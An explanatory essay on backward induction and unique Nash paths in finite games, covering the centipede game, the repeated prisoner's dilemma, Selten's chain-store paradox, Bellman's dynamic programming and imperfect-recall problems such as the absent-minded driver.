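# Backward induction and the unique Nash path in finite games

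## What are backward induction and a Nash path?

Backward induction is a method for solving a finite game by finding the best final moves, using them to find the best moves just before, and repeating this back to the start. Economists and political scientists apply it to bargaining, price wars, vetoes and military threats. In certain games it gives a result that many people find hard to believe. For example, it implies that two players who know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times will defect in every round, even though both would gain by cooperating. Some theorists regard this as a proof about what rational players must do, while others suspect that the argument assumes its conclusion.

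### Nash equilibrium

A game has players, moves available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can go. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that outcome. The textbook *Sequential Games* distinguishes payoffs from money because a player may care about more than their own winnings, and the payoffs already include everything the player cares about.

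The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) opens with two robbers in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". One convenient set of payoffs, with Player 1's number first, is this:

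| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both players would gain by switching together, but the definition considers only changes by one player at a time. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3.

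### Histories, strategies and paths

When both players choose once, at the same time, a strategy is just a move. When they move in turn, a strategy is no longer the same as a move. David Hume described neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would benefit from the other's help, but the farmer who could help first expects nothing in return and so refuses, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the story as a prisoner's dilemma in which Player 2 sees Player 1's move before choosing.

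Such a game can be drawn as a tree that starts at a single point, the root, and branches wherever a player has a choice. Each point on the tree corresponds to a history, the sequence of moves made so far. Player 2 may have to choose at either of two histories, one in which Player 1 has helped and one in which Player 1 has refused. A strategy is a plan that names a move for every history at which the player might have to choose. Player 2 therefore has four strategies: always help, always refuse, copy Player 1, or do the opposite. Player 1 chooses only at the root and so has two strategies.

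In the table, if Player 1 helps, Player 2 gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping back. If Player 1 refuses, Player 2 gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. Player 2 therefore refuses either way. Player 1 foresees this and also refuses, because refusing then gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 and helping gives 0. Leaving aside randomised strategies, the only Nash equilibrium is for Player 1 to refuse and Player 2 to plan to refuse whatever Player 1 does.

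A Nash path is the sequence of moves that occurs when players follow a Nash equilibrium. Here it is "refuse, refuse". The path contains less information than the equilibrium because it leaves out what Player 2 would have done if Player 1 had helped.

*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) defines these ideas formally. The first stage has one history, the empty one. Each history at stage *m* + 1 consists of a history at stage *m* followed by one combination of moves available there. A strategy for player *i* is a function that assigns an available move to each history at which *i* has a real choice. Without randomisation, one strategy per player determines exactly one path from the root to an end point. Different strategies often lead to the same path, because they may differ only at histories that the path never reaches. Having a single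 Nash path is therefore a weaker condition than having a single Nash equilibrium.

### Subgames and empty threats

Some Nash equilibria rely on threats that a player would do better not to carry out. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, gives a Cold War example. The Soviet Union either attacks Western Europe or does nothing. If it attacks, the United States can respond with nuclear weapons, for an American payoff of 0, or with conventional forces, for a payoff of 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the Americans plan a nuclear response and the Soviets do nothing. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The nuclear plan doesn't reduce the American payoff because the Soviets never attack. But if they did attack, the Americans would do better to respond with conventional forces. The economist Thomas Schelling called such threats incredible.

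Theorists exclude such cases by examining subgames. A subgame begins at some history, includes everything that can follow, and can be treated as a game of its own. A subgame-perfect equilibrium consists of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. The American decision after an attack is a subgame with one player, and the nuclear response is not optimal there. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore the other Nash equilibrium, in which the Soviets attack and the Americans fight a conventional war.

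Kamiński describes backward induction as a way of shrinking a game. The analyst starts with a decision after which the game ends whatever the player does, records the move with the highest payoff for that player, and replaces the decision with the payoffs from that move. The analyst repeats this step on the smaller game until a single set of payoffs remains. The recorded moves, including those at histories that never occur, make up the players' strategies. If no ties arise, the order in which decisions are replaced makes no difference, and the result is one set of strategies. If moves tie for the highest payoff, the analyst has to follow each of them separately.

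Basic backward induction applies to finite games of perfect information, in which players never move simultaneously and everyone knows all earlier moves. In these games, it yields exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

### The three-move centipede

Two games carry much of the dispute over the method. The shorter is a version of the centipede, which Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, introduced in a longer form. The three-move version comes from Asheim and Brunnschweiler. Player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of (2, 0), or continue. Player 2 can then stop, for (1, 3), or continue. Player 1 then has the last move and either stops, for (4, 2), or continues, for (3, 5). Backward induction takes the moves in reverse:

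1. At the last move Player 1 gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so Player 1 stops. The analyst replaces this decision with (4, 2).
2. Player 2 now gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so Player 2 stops. The analyst replaces this decision with (1, 3).
3. At the start Player 1 gets 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so Player 1 stops.

The game ends at its first move, with 2 for Player 1 and 0 for Player 2. If both players had always continued, they would have received 3 and 5. If Player 1 had stopped at the last opportunity, they would have received 4 and 2, which is also better for both than 2 and 0.

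The same game also fits in a table of whole plans:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Continue, then stop | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue, then continue | 1, 3 | 3, 5 |

Only the top left cell is stable. In every other cell, at least one player gains by moving to another cell in the same row or column. From the bottom right, for example, Player 1 can get 4 instead of 3 by stopping at the last move.

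That one cell nevertheless contains two Nash equilibria. A strategy for Player 1 must name a move at the last history, even if Player 1 stops at once and never reaches it. "Stop, and I would stop later" and "stop, and I would continue later" give the same payoffs whatever Player 2 does, so Asheim and Brunnschweiler list them in a single row. Only the first is subgame-perfect. The second plans a bad move at a history that Player 1 has already ruled out, but it does not rely on a threat.

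The contrast is greater in longer centipede games. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, consider one with 100 moves. At the last move, Player 2 gets 203 by stopping and 202 by continuing, so Player 2 stops. Backward induction from that choice leads Player 1 to stop at the first move, which gives each player 2. If both players had always continued, each would have received 202.

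### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The other game is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above, repeated *N* times. Both players know *N* and see the result of each round before the next begins, and each player's payoff is the sum over all rounds. They move simultaneously within a round, so the game lacks perfect information. Backward induction then requires solving a small simultaneous game at each stage instead of picking one player's best move, but dominance makes this easy.

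Round *N* is the last, and the players' totals from earlier rounds are already fixed. Defecting in round *N* earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes. Both players therefore defect after every history, and each gets 1 in that round.

In round *N* − 1, the players know that the last round will bring each of them 1 regardless of what they do now. The total payoffs from their current choice are therefore those in the original table with 1 added to every number: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 1 for the other. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the differences between them, so defecting is still better by 1. The same argument applies in earlier rounds, where the amount added is 2 in round *N* − 2 and *k* in round *N* − *k*. By mathematical induction, both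 players defect in every round and after every history.

Each player ends with *N*, but would have ended with 2*N* if both had cooperated throughout. Over 100 rounds, each gets 100 instead of 200.

Backward induction saves a great deal of work by replacing the comparison of whole strategies with a repeated comparison of two moves. In two rounds a player may have to choose at five histories (one at the start and four after the first round), which makes 2⁵ = 32 strategies. In ten rounds there are 349,525 such histories, which makes 2 to the power of 349,525 strategies, too many to write out in a table.

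This game, too, has Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect. Suppose that *N* = 2 and Player 1 always defects. Player 2 also defects in round one, but would cooperate in round two if Player 2 had cooperated in round one. That condition is never met, and Player 1 cannot change this, so each strategy is a best reply to the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, the strategy of defecting unless the *other* player has cooperated at a certain point. With the payoffs used here, this strategy can fail to form an equilibrium. If Player 2 will answer cooperation in round one with cooperation in round two, Player 1 loses 1 by cooperating first but gains 2 by then defecting, so constant defection is no longer a best reply. Moves off the path therefore matter to a Nash equilibrium when one player alone could reach them. Still, all the Nash equilibria of the repeated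 dilemma share a single path, and in that sense Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), could call defection at each stage the only equilibrium.

### From chess to the chain store

In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess and found no backward induction in it, although textbooks often credit the method to that paper. Zermelo asked how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and argued that no position has to occur twice. Schwalbe and Walker write that the earliest proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, and that Harold Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction, in 1953.

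Doubts that players would always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are nearly as old as the game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and they did not always defect. One of Nash's written comments on the experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), the first work to print the name "prisoner's dilemma", made the puzzle widely known. Luce and Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate when the game is repeated. The experiments in Lave's *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960) produced enough cooperation to support that view.

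The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the modern solution concept, subgame perfection, in a 1965 article about an oligopoly. Econlib quotes his later remark that he had not suspected people would cite the article almost exclusively for that definition. In 1975 he proposed a stricter test, under which strategies must remain optimal even when every move has a tiny chance of happening by mistake. Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that Selten ensured this test leads to backward induction by treating a player who moves several times as several agents who move once each. In the centipede, Player 1's first and last moves would then belong to different decision makers. This choice is substantive because people ordinarily take someone's earlier conduct as a guide to their later conduct.

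Selten also raised the best-known problem for backward induction. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, published as a journal article in 1978) describes a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, in turn. A competitor who stays out gets 1 and leaves the store with 5. If the competitor enters, the store can accept it, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. In the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would accept entry, and the competitor enters. The 19th competitor can work this out and enters too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The store collects 40 in total. If it had fought the first five entrants and deterred the other 15 by doing so, it would have collected 75.

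Selten said that he would try deterrence if he were in the store's place. In a passage that Kaneko and Ishikawa quote, he added that mathematically trained people agree that the induction is logically valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

In his 1981 article, Rosenthal kept backward induction but dropped the assumption that later players are certain to choose what is best for them. In one of his examples, Player 1 can take *x* dollars or leave the decision to Player 2, who chooses between nothing for both and a million dollars for Player 1 with one dollar for Player 2. Under strict backward induction, Player 1 leaves the decision to Player 2 whenever *x* is below a million. Most people whom Rosenthal asked wanted to know more about Player 2. Told only that Player 2 was very sensible and that both players would stay anonymous, they always named a sum below a million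 at which they would rather take the money. Rosenthal concluded that a player should assign probabilities to all later moves, as one would to the weather, and work backwards from those.

To illustrate, Rosenthal supposed that everyone expects a player to choose the better of two moves with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. In the three-move centipede, this gives Player 1 a 0.9 chance of stopping at the last move. Player 2 then expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 from continuing and 3 from stopping, and so stops with probability 0.78. At the first move, Player 1 expects about 1.66 from continuing and 2 from stopping. Stopping is still better at all three moves, but its advantage falls from 1 at the last move to 0.7 at the second and 0.34 at the first. In a longer centipede of the same pattern, continuing is already slightly better at the fourth move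 from the end. The probability of continuing keeps rising at earlier moves, and in Rosenthal's own example it reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the first move.

One may well doubt that particular formula, as Rosenthal did. But the calculation still works backwards, like the standard one, and can end on a different path because it starts from a different forecast of later moves. The standard forecast is that players will choose as the solution prescribes at every history, even one that could arise only if somebody had already departed from the solution, and that earlier movers rely on this. Does backward induction prove that immediate stopping and unbroken defection are the only paths open to rational players, or does it assume something about later choices that already yields that result?

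## When is backward induction a valid way to optimise?

When one person makes every move, there are no other players whose behaviour must be guessed, so backward induction is a method for finding the best plan. Mathematicians know the conditions under which it works. These conditions also apply to games, and some objections to using backward induction there amount to denying one of them.

### One chooser, many stages

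The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed a general theory of decisions in stages and named it dynamic programming. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) sought the best plan by looking for a rule that gives the next decision from the current state, meaning whatever still matters for the rest of the process. In a game tree, the history can serve as the state. Bellman contrasted this approach with the classical one of comparing every possible sequence of decisions, which soon becomes unmanageable, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

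The alternative rests on what Bellman called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal plan must themselves be optimal from the state to which it led. Let *f*ₙ(*s*) be the most that a chooser can get from state *s* with *n* decisions left, and let *s*ₐ be the state that follows decision *a*. Then

*f*ₙ(*s*) = maxₐ *f*ₙ₋₁(*s*ₐ).

When no decisions are left, *f*₀(*s*) is the payoff from ending in *s*. The chooser computes *f*₁ from *f*₀, then *f*₂ from *f*₁, and so on. If chance also affects the next state, the chooser averages *f*ₙ₋₁ over the possible next states before taking the maximum. The value *f*ₙ(*s*) is unique even if several plans tie for best.

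One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one fragile machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed share of the gold in a mine or breaks the machine for good. Suppose, for illustration, that Anaconda holds 100 kg and Bonanza 40 kg, that a successful use extracts half of what is there, and that the machine survives with probability 0.6 in Anaconda and 0.9 in Bonanza. With two uses there are four plans:

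| First use | Second use, if the machine survives | Expected gold |
|---|---|---|
| Anaconda | Anaconda | 39 kg |
| Anaconda | Bonanza | 40.8 kg |
| Bonanza | Anaconda | 45 kg |
| Bonanza | Bonanza | 26.1 kg |

Backward induction finds the best plan without the table. After a first use in Anaconda, 50 kg and 40 kg remain, and the best second use is in Bonanza, for an expected 18 kg. After a first use in Bonanza, 100 kg and 20 kg remain, and the best second use is in Anaconda, for an expected 30 kg. Starting in Anaconda therefore yields an expected 0.6 × (50 + 18) = 40.8 kg, and starting in Bonanza yields 0.9 × (20 + 30) = 45 kg. Starting in Bonanza is better, although a single use of the machine yields more in Anaconda (30 kg expected, against 18 kg).

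The shortcut works because of the way the expected payoff is put together. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of first move *x*, *P*(*y*|*x*) the probability of second move *y* after *x*, and *u*(*x*, *y*) the payoff. The expected payoff of a plan is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*|*x*) × *u*(*x*, *y*) over all pairs of moves. The choice after a given *x* appears only in the terms for that *x*, and its weight *P*(*x*) is never negative. A better choice after one history therefore costs nothing after any other. The chooser can find the best *y* for each *x* separately and then compare the first moves:

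max over whole plans = maxₓ [ max over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ].

Backward induction is a valid way to optimise under three conditions. First, the chooser must know everything that matters in the history when it is time to move, because a plan can give different moves at two histories only if the chooser can tell them apart. Second, the chooser must be able to change the move at each history while keeping the moves at all other histories fixed, which is called functional independence. Third, the chooser's preferences must stay the same throughout.

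The third condition is the easiest to break. Suppose that in the morning someone values an evening at a party with one drink at 3, an evening at home at 2 and a party with many drinks at 1, but once at the party will prefer many drinks. The party with one drink is the best plan by the morning's preferences, but the person will not stop at one. Working backwards with the evening's preferences at the last step leads to staying at home, for 2. That may be wise, but it is no longer the best of all plans. It is a best reply to a forecast of what a later self will do, so the problem has in effect become a game with several players. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that economists since Robert Strotz have modelled such a person as a collection of selves who each control one decision.

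### Tied choices and correlated moves

Gagen (2013) examines the second condition more closely in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory*, a self-published book that criticises the standard use of backward induction. To optimise the last stage, the analyst calculates how the expected payoff changes with *P*(*y*|*x*) while holding *P*(*x*) constant. Gagen points out that this is legitimate only if the two distributions are functionally independent. In an *N*-stage game, the nested maxima require the same assumption at every stage.

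A small decision problem from the book shows what is at stake. One person chooses 0 or 1 twice, with these payoffs:

| | Second move 0 | Second move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First move 0** | 0 | 3 |
| **First move 1** | 2 | 1 |

If the second move is free, the best reply to 0 is 1, which gives 3, and the best reply to 1 is 0, which gives 2. The person therefore starts with 0 and gets 3. Now suppose that some mechanism forces the second move to repeat the first. Playing 0 twice gives 0 and playing 1 twice gives 1, so the best first move is 1. Someone who still used ordinary backward induction would start with 0, expecting to choose 1 next and get 3, but would have to repeat 0 and get nothing.

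Backward induction does not require moves to be uncorrelated. Gagen implies that it does when he writes that players can optimise variables separately only if the variables are statistically independent, but his own formulas provide a counterexample. Let *p* be the probability that the first move is 1, *q* the probability that 1 follows 0, and *r* the probability that 1 follows 1. If *q* = 0 and *r* = 1, the second move always copies the first, and the correlation between the moves is exactly 1 for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. But *q* and *r* are still separate numbers, and whoever makes the second move could set either of them differently.

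Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and the second mover earns 1 for matching the first move and 0 otherwise. Under backward induction, the second mover plays 0 after 0 and 1 after 1. If the first mover tosses a coin, the two moves will be perfectly correlated. This copying results from the optimisation and does not invalidate it. Backward induction fails only when a rule imposes the copying in advance and leaves the second mover no choice.

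A rule that fixes some later moves as functions of earlier ones can never raise a single chooser's best attainable payoff, because it only removes available plans. In a game it can, because it may change what other players do. Gagen and Kae Nemoto use this possibility in their constrained equilibria, which they compute after imposing such rules.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein devised an example in which one person's later choice depends on the earlier one. A driver on a highway has to take the second exit to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two exits look alike, and at the second the driver will not remember having passed the first, so whatever the driver decides to do at an exit applies to both.

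Consider first a driver with a good memory, who continues with probability *c*₁ at the first exit and *c*₂ at the second. The expected payoff is

*c*₁ × [4(1 − *c*₂) + *c*₂] = *c*₁(4 − 3*c*₂).

Backward induction sets *c*₂ to 0, because getting home is better than staying at the motel, and then sets *c*₁ to 1. The driver gets home and receives 4.

The absent-minded driver has only one number to choose, because *c*₁ and *c*₂ must both equal *c*. The expected payoff becomes 4*c* − 3*c*². Always exiting gives 0, always continuing gives 1, and tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The maximum lies where the slope, 4 − 6*c*, is zero, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

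Backward induction can't find this plan. It would start by choosing to exit at the second exit, because 4 is better than 1, but the same decision also takes the driver off the highway at the first exit, for a payoff of 0. The problem therefore has to be solved as a whole. Randomising also helps here, which is unusual. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a single chooser can gain from randomising only if the same decision point can come up twice on one path.

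They also noticed that the driver may want to change the plan on reaching an exit, and called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not contradict each other. They argued in part that a driver at one exit cannot choose the action at both exits at once, a point that *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) restates.

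Forgetting makes large problems much harder to solve. If a player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did, a computer can solve any one-person problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, *Imperfect-Recall Games*, 2024). Without perfect recall, the expected payoff can contain squares and higher powers of the same probability, like the *c*² above. Finding the best plan is then NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large cases. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 61 such problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan whenever it finishes failed on all but tiny ones, so the researchers settled for methods that find plans that no small change can improve.

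### The coin game

The first condition can also fail when a player remembers everything they saw but never saw part of the history. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a zero-sum game in which only Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can either sell the coin, which is worth 0.5 on heads and −0.5 on tails, or play. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

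Backward induction would have to begin with Player 2's guess, the last move of the game. But the best guess can't be determined only from what follows it. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability *g*, playing is worth 1 − 2*g* to Player 1 on heads and 2*g* − 1 on tails. Player 1 compares each value with the value of selling.

- If Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 sells on heads for 0.5 and plays on tails for 1, an average of 0.75.
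- If Player 2 always guesses tails, Player 1 plays on heads for 1 and sells on tails for −0.5, an average of 0.25.
- If Player 2 guesses heads with probability 1/4, playing is worth 0.5 on heads and −0.5 on tails, exactly the same as selling. Player 1 averages 0.

Player 2 can do no better than this last result, because Player 1 can always secure an average of 0 by selling every time. More generally, Player 1's best average is the distance between *g* and 1/4.

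If we swap the values of selling, so that it brings −0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, the best probability of guessing heads becomes 3/4, even though the moves, the payoffs and the fair coin are the same in the part of the game where Player 2 guesses. This probability depends on what Player 1 could have earned in the selling branch, which the players did not enter, because those earnings determine which coins Player 1 keeps and plays.

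The method can still fail if Player 2 is given a fixed belief about the coin, as Brown and Sandholm show. Suppose Player 2 believes that Player 1 plays on 3/4 of heads and 1/2 of tails. When Player 1 plays, the odds are then 3 to 2 in favour of heads, so Player 2's best reply is to guess heads every time. But that reply gives Player 1 a reason to make the belief false by selling on heads and playing only on tails, which earns an average of 0.75.

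In their poker research, Brown and Sandholm deal with this by including in each partial problem what the opponent could have obtained elsewhere. Their techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They use a broader definition of "subgame" that includes the part of the game after "play", which the usual definition excludes because it can begin at either of two histories that Player 2 cannot tell apart.

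The usual definition of a subgame identifies where an analyst can safely work backwards. Kamiński (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, proves that the method still works in games with hidden or simultaneous moves if the analyst replaces whole subgames, instead of single decisions, with their equilibrium payoffs. For strategies without randomisation, and for a broad class of randomised ones, this yields exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. The payoffs must come from a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the replaced subgame, because other Nash equilibria may rely on empty threats.

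Backward induction works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the players know the full history at the start of each round, so a new subgame begins there. In the coin game, if selling ends the game, the only subgame is the whole game, so there is no smaller subgame to solve first and remove. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) gives an algorithm for such games that adjusts strategies and beliefs about hidden history together until they fit each other.

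### Several players and the one-deviation principle

Even when every player sees and remembers everything, a player in a game needs a forecast at each history of what the others will do, which a one-person problem doesn't require. *Sequential Games* represents this forecast as a set of probabilities for each history and holds it fixed while the player plans. The calculation is Bellman's with an extra average. For each of their own moves, the player averages the value of what follows over the others' possible moves, using the forecast as weights, and then picks the move with the highest average. The textbook calls this "folding back".

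A plan found in this way also passes a simpler test, which is that the player can never gain by changing the move at a single history and then returning to the plan. By the one-deviation principle, a plan in a finite game with observed moves and a fixed forecast passes this test if and only if it is optimal from every history onwards.

One direction is obvious, since a change at one history is itself a possible new plan. For the other direction, suppose that no single change helps, and consider any larger change. At the last histories where it departs from the plan, each departure is a single change, because the two agree from there on. The player can therefore undo these departures without loss. The same argument then applies to the departures just before them, and so on back to the original plan, so the larger change brings no gain either.

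The principle relies on the same conditions as before. Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper includes a longer version of the driver's problem, with three indistinguishable exits. The first two are worth 0, the third is worth 10, and driving past all three is worth 1. A plan to always exit passes the one-deviation test, because continuing once and then returning to the plan means leaving at the second exit, still for 0. But a driver who continues with probability 20/27 at every exit has an expected payoff of about 1.83.

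Backward induction is valid for players with good memories, but the plan it gives is best only relative to a forecast of the other players' moves. In the three-move centipede, let *b* be the probability that Player 1 assigns to Player 2's continuing. At the last move, Player 1 would stop and get 4. Continuing at the start is therefore worth (1 − *b*) × 1 + *b* × 4 = 1 + 3*b*, while stopping is worth 2. If *b* is above 1/3, the optimal plan is to continue at the start and stop at the last move. Rosenthal's illustrative formula put *b* at 0.22 and the standard solution puts it at 0, so under either forecast the optimal plan is to stop at the start.

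The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a more striking case. Suppose Player 1 is certain that Player 2 will play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Player 1's previous move. Player 1 defects in the last round. In any earlier round, defecting raises Player 1's payoff by 1 in that round but lowers it by 2 in the next, because Player 2 then defects. Folding back therefore leads Player 1 to cooperate in every round but the last. Over 100 rounds, Player 1 expects 99 × 2 + 3 = 201, compared with 102 from constant defection.

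Player 1 has optimised correctly given the forecast that Player 2 will play tit for tat. The plan satisfies Bellman's principle, and no single deviation from it would raise Player 1's payoff. The standard argument for defection is that the forecast is wrong, because tit for tat requires Player 2 to answer cooperation with cooperation in the last round, when Player 2 would gain by defecting.

*Sequential Games* describes backward induction in games as an "inter-personal" kind of folding back. The analyst folds back for all the players together and uses the moves found for each player as the other players' forecast of what that player will do. The one-deviation principle makes it easy to check that the resulting strategies are subgame-perfect, but it takes these forecasts as given and doesn't explain why a player should hold them.

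The forecast must also cover histories to which the player gave zero probability. A plan that is best at the outset is automatically best at every history to which the player gives positive probability, but it may include any choice at the others. If one of those other histories occurs, the rules of probability don't determine how to revise the old forecast, so the player has to form a new one. In the three-move centipede, Player 2 chooses only after Player 1 has continued. If Player 2 was certain that Player 1 would stop at once, Player 2 must therefore predict Player 1's last move just after that first prediction has proved wrong.

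## When does the argument leave only one path?

The claim that backward induction leaves only one path can mean three things. The weakest is that backward induction yields one path, even if several sets of strategies lead to it. A stronger claim is that it yields exactly one strategy for each player. The third is that every Nash equilibrium of the game, including those that are not subgame-perfect, follows that path. All three are true of the three-move centipede and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only some are true of other games that look much the same.

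### Ties and stage games

In a finite game of perfect information, backward induction yields one strategy for each player if there is never a tie between best moves. Ties cannot occur if no player gets the same payoff at two different end points.

A single tie can change the whole path. Suppose that in the three-move centipede Player 1's last move leads to (4, 2) after stopping and (4, 5) after continuing, instead of (3, 5). Player 1 now gets 4 either way, and the analyst has to follow both moves:

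- If Player 1 would stop, Player 2 gets 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping, and so stops. Player 1 therefore stops at once, and the payoffs are (2, 0).
- If Player 1 would continue, Player 2 gets 5 by continuing, and so continues. Player 1 therefore continues at the start as well, and the payoffs are (4, 5).

Both solutions are subgame-perfect, although one ends the game at the first move and the other runs to the last.

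Some ties leave the path or the payoffs unchanged. If the last move leads to (4, 2) or (4, 1), Player 1 again has two best last moves, but Player 2 prefers to stop for 3 in either case. Player 1 then has two strategies that survive backward induction, but the game ends at the first move under both. In an example from Kamiński, Alice can end the game with 1 for each player or let Bob choose between 1 each and 0 each. Bob would choose 1 each, so Alice has two best moves and the game has two paths with the same payoffs.

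In a finitely repeated game, uniqueness depends on the stage game, the game that the players face in each round. If it has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the players must play that equilibrium in the last round after every history. This adds the same amount to every payoff in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start as it did for the dilemma. If the stage game has two equilibria, the players can repeat either one in every round, so at least two subgame-perfect equilibria exist. Backward induction therefore gives one strategy each exactly when the stage game has one equilibrium. (If that equilibrium requires the players to randomise, what is unique is the probability of each path.)

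Ties can also add equilibria to a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone cooperator gets 1 instead of 0, the same as under mutual defection, then it is an equilibrium for Player 1 to cooperate and Player 2 to defect. Player 1 gets 1 with either move, and Player 2 would fall from 3 to 2 by cooperating. The reverse case is also an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore wrong that mutual defection is still the only equilibrium in "weak" prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting is sometimes only as good as cooperating.

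Three rounds of this weak dilemma are enough to sustain mutual cooperation in round one. The players take turns being the lone defector in rounds two and three, which gives each of them 1 + 3 = 4 over those rounds. If either defects in round one, both defect in rounds two and three, and each gets only 2. Defecting in round one therefore gains a player 1 but loses 2 later, so neither does it. Neither player gains by deviating in rounds two or three either, because play in each of those rounds is a stage equilibrium whatever has happened before.

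### One Nash path in the dilemma and the centipede

With the original payoffs, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated dilemma has the same path, and the proof does not use backward induction. Suppose somebody cooperates on the path of a Nash equilibrium. Let *t* be the last round in which anyone cooperates, and let Player 1 be a player who cooperates in that round. Player 1 could instead follow the same strategy before round *t*, then defect in round *t* and every later round.

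1. Nothing changes before round *t*, so Player 2 makes the same move in round *t* as before. Player 1 gets exactly 1 more in that round.
2. On the old path both players defected in every later round, and Player 1 got 1 each time. By defecting in those rounds Player 1 still gets at least 1 each time: 1 if Player 2 defects and 3 if Player 2 cooperates.

Player 1 gains at least 1 in total, so the players were not in equilibrium. If players randomise, the same argument applies to the last round in which anyone cooperates with positive probability. The argument also extends to correlated equilibria.

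The proof makes no assumption about how Player 2 would respond to the surprise in round *t*. Even if the response were vindictive or random, Player 1 would lose nothing, because a defector's worst possible outcome is the one Player 1 was going to get anyway. Backward induction, by contrast, requires a prediction of play after every history.

Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proves a more general version. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who responds optimally. In the dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect. If every equilibrium of a stage game gives the players their minmax payoffs, then every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game also gives them those payoffs on average, however many rounds there are. Sorin notes that the result doesn't require dominant moves, and gives an example in which the only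 stage equilibrium is randomised.

A similar proof works for the centipede. Suppose a Nash equilibrium leads past the first move. If nobody stops, the last mover could gain by stopping. If somebody stops at a later move, the player who moved just before could have gained by stopping first. In the three-move game, the gain is 1 in each case. So every Nash equilibrium ends at the first move. The proof again requires no assumption about unreached histories, this time because stopping ends the game and nobody can respond.

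A Nash equilibrium still limits the plans for those histories. In the three-move game, as calculated earlier, Player 1 stops at once only if Player 2 would stop with probability at least 2/3. This limit holds because stopping must be a best reply for Player 1, but many plans satisfy it.

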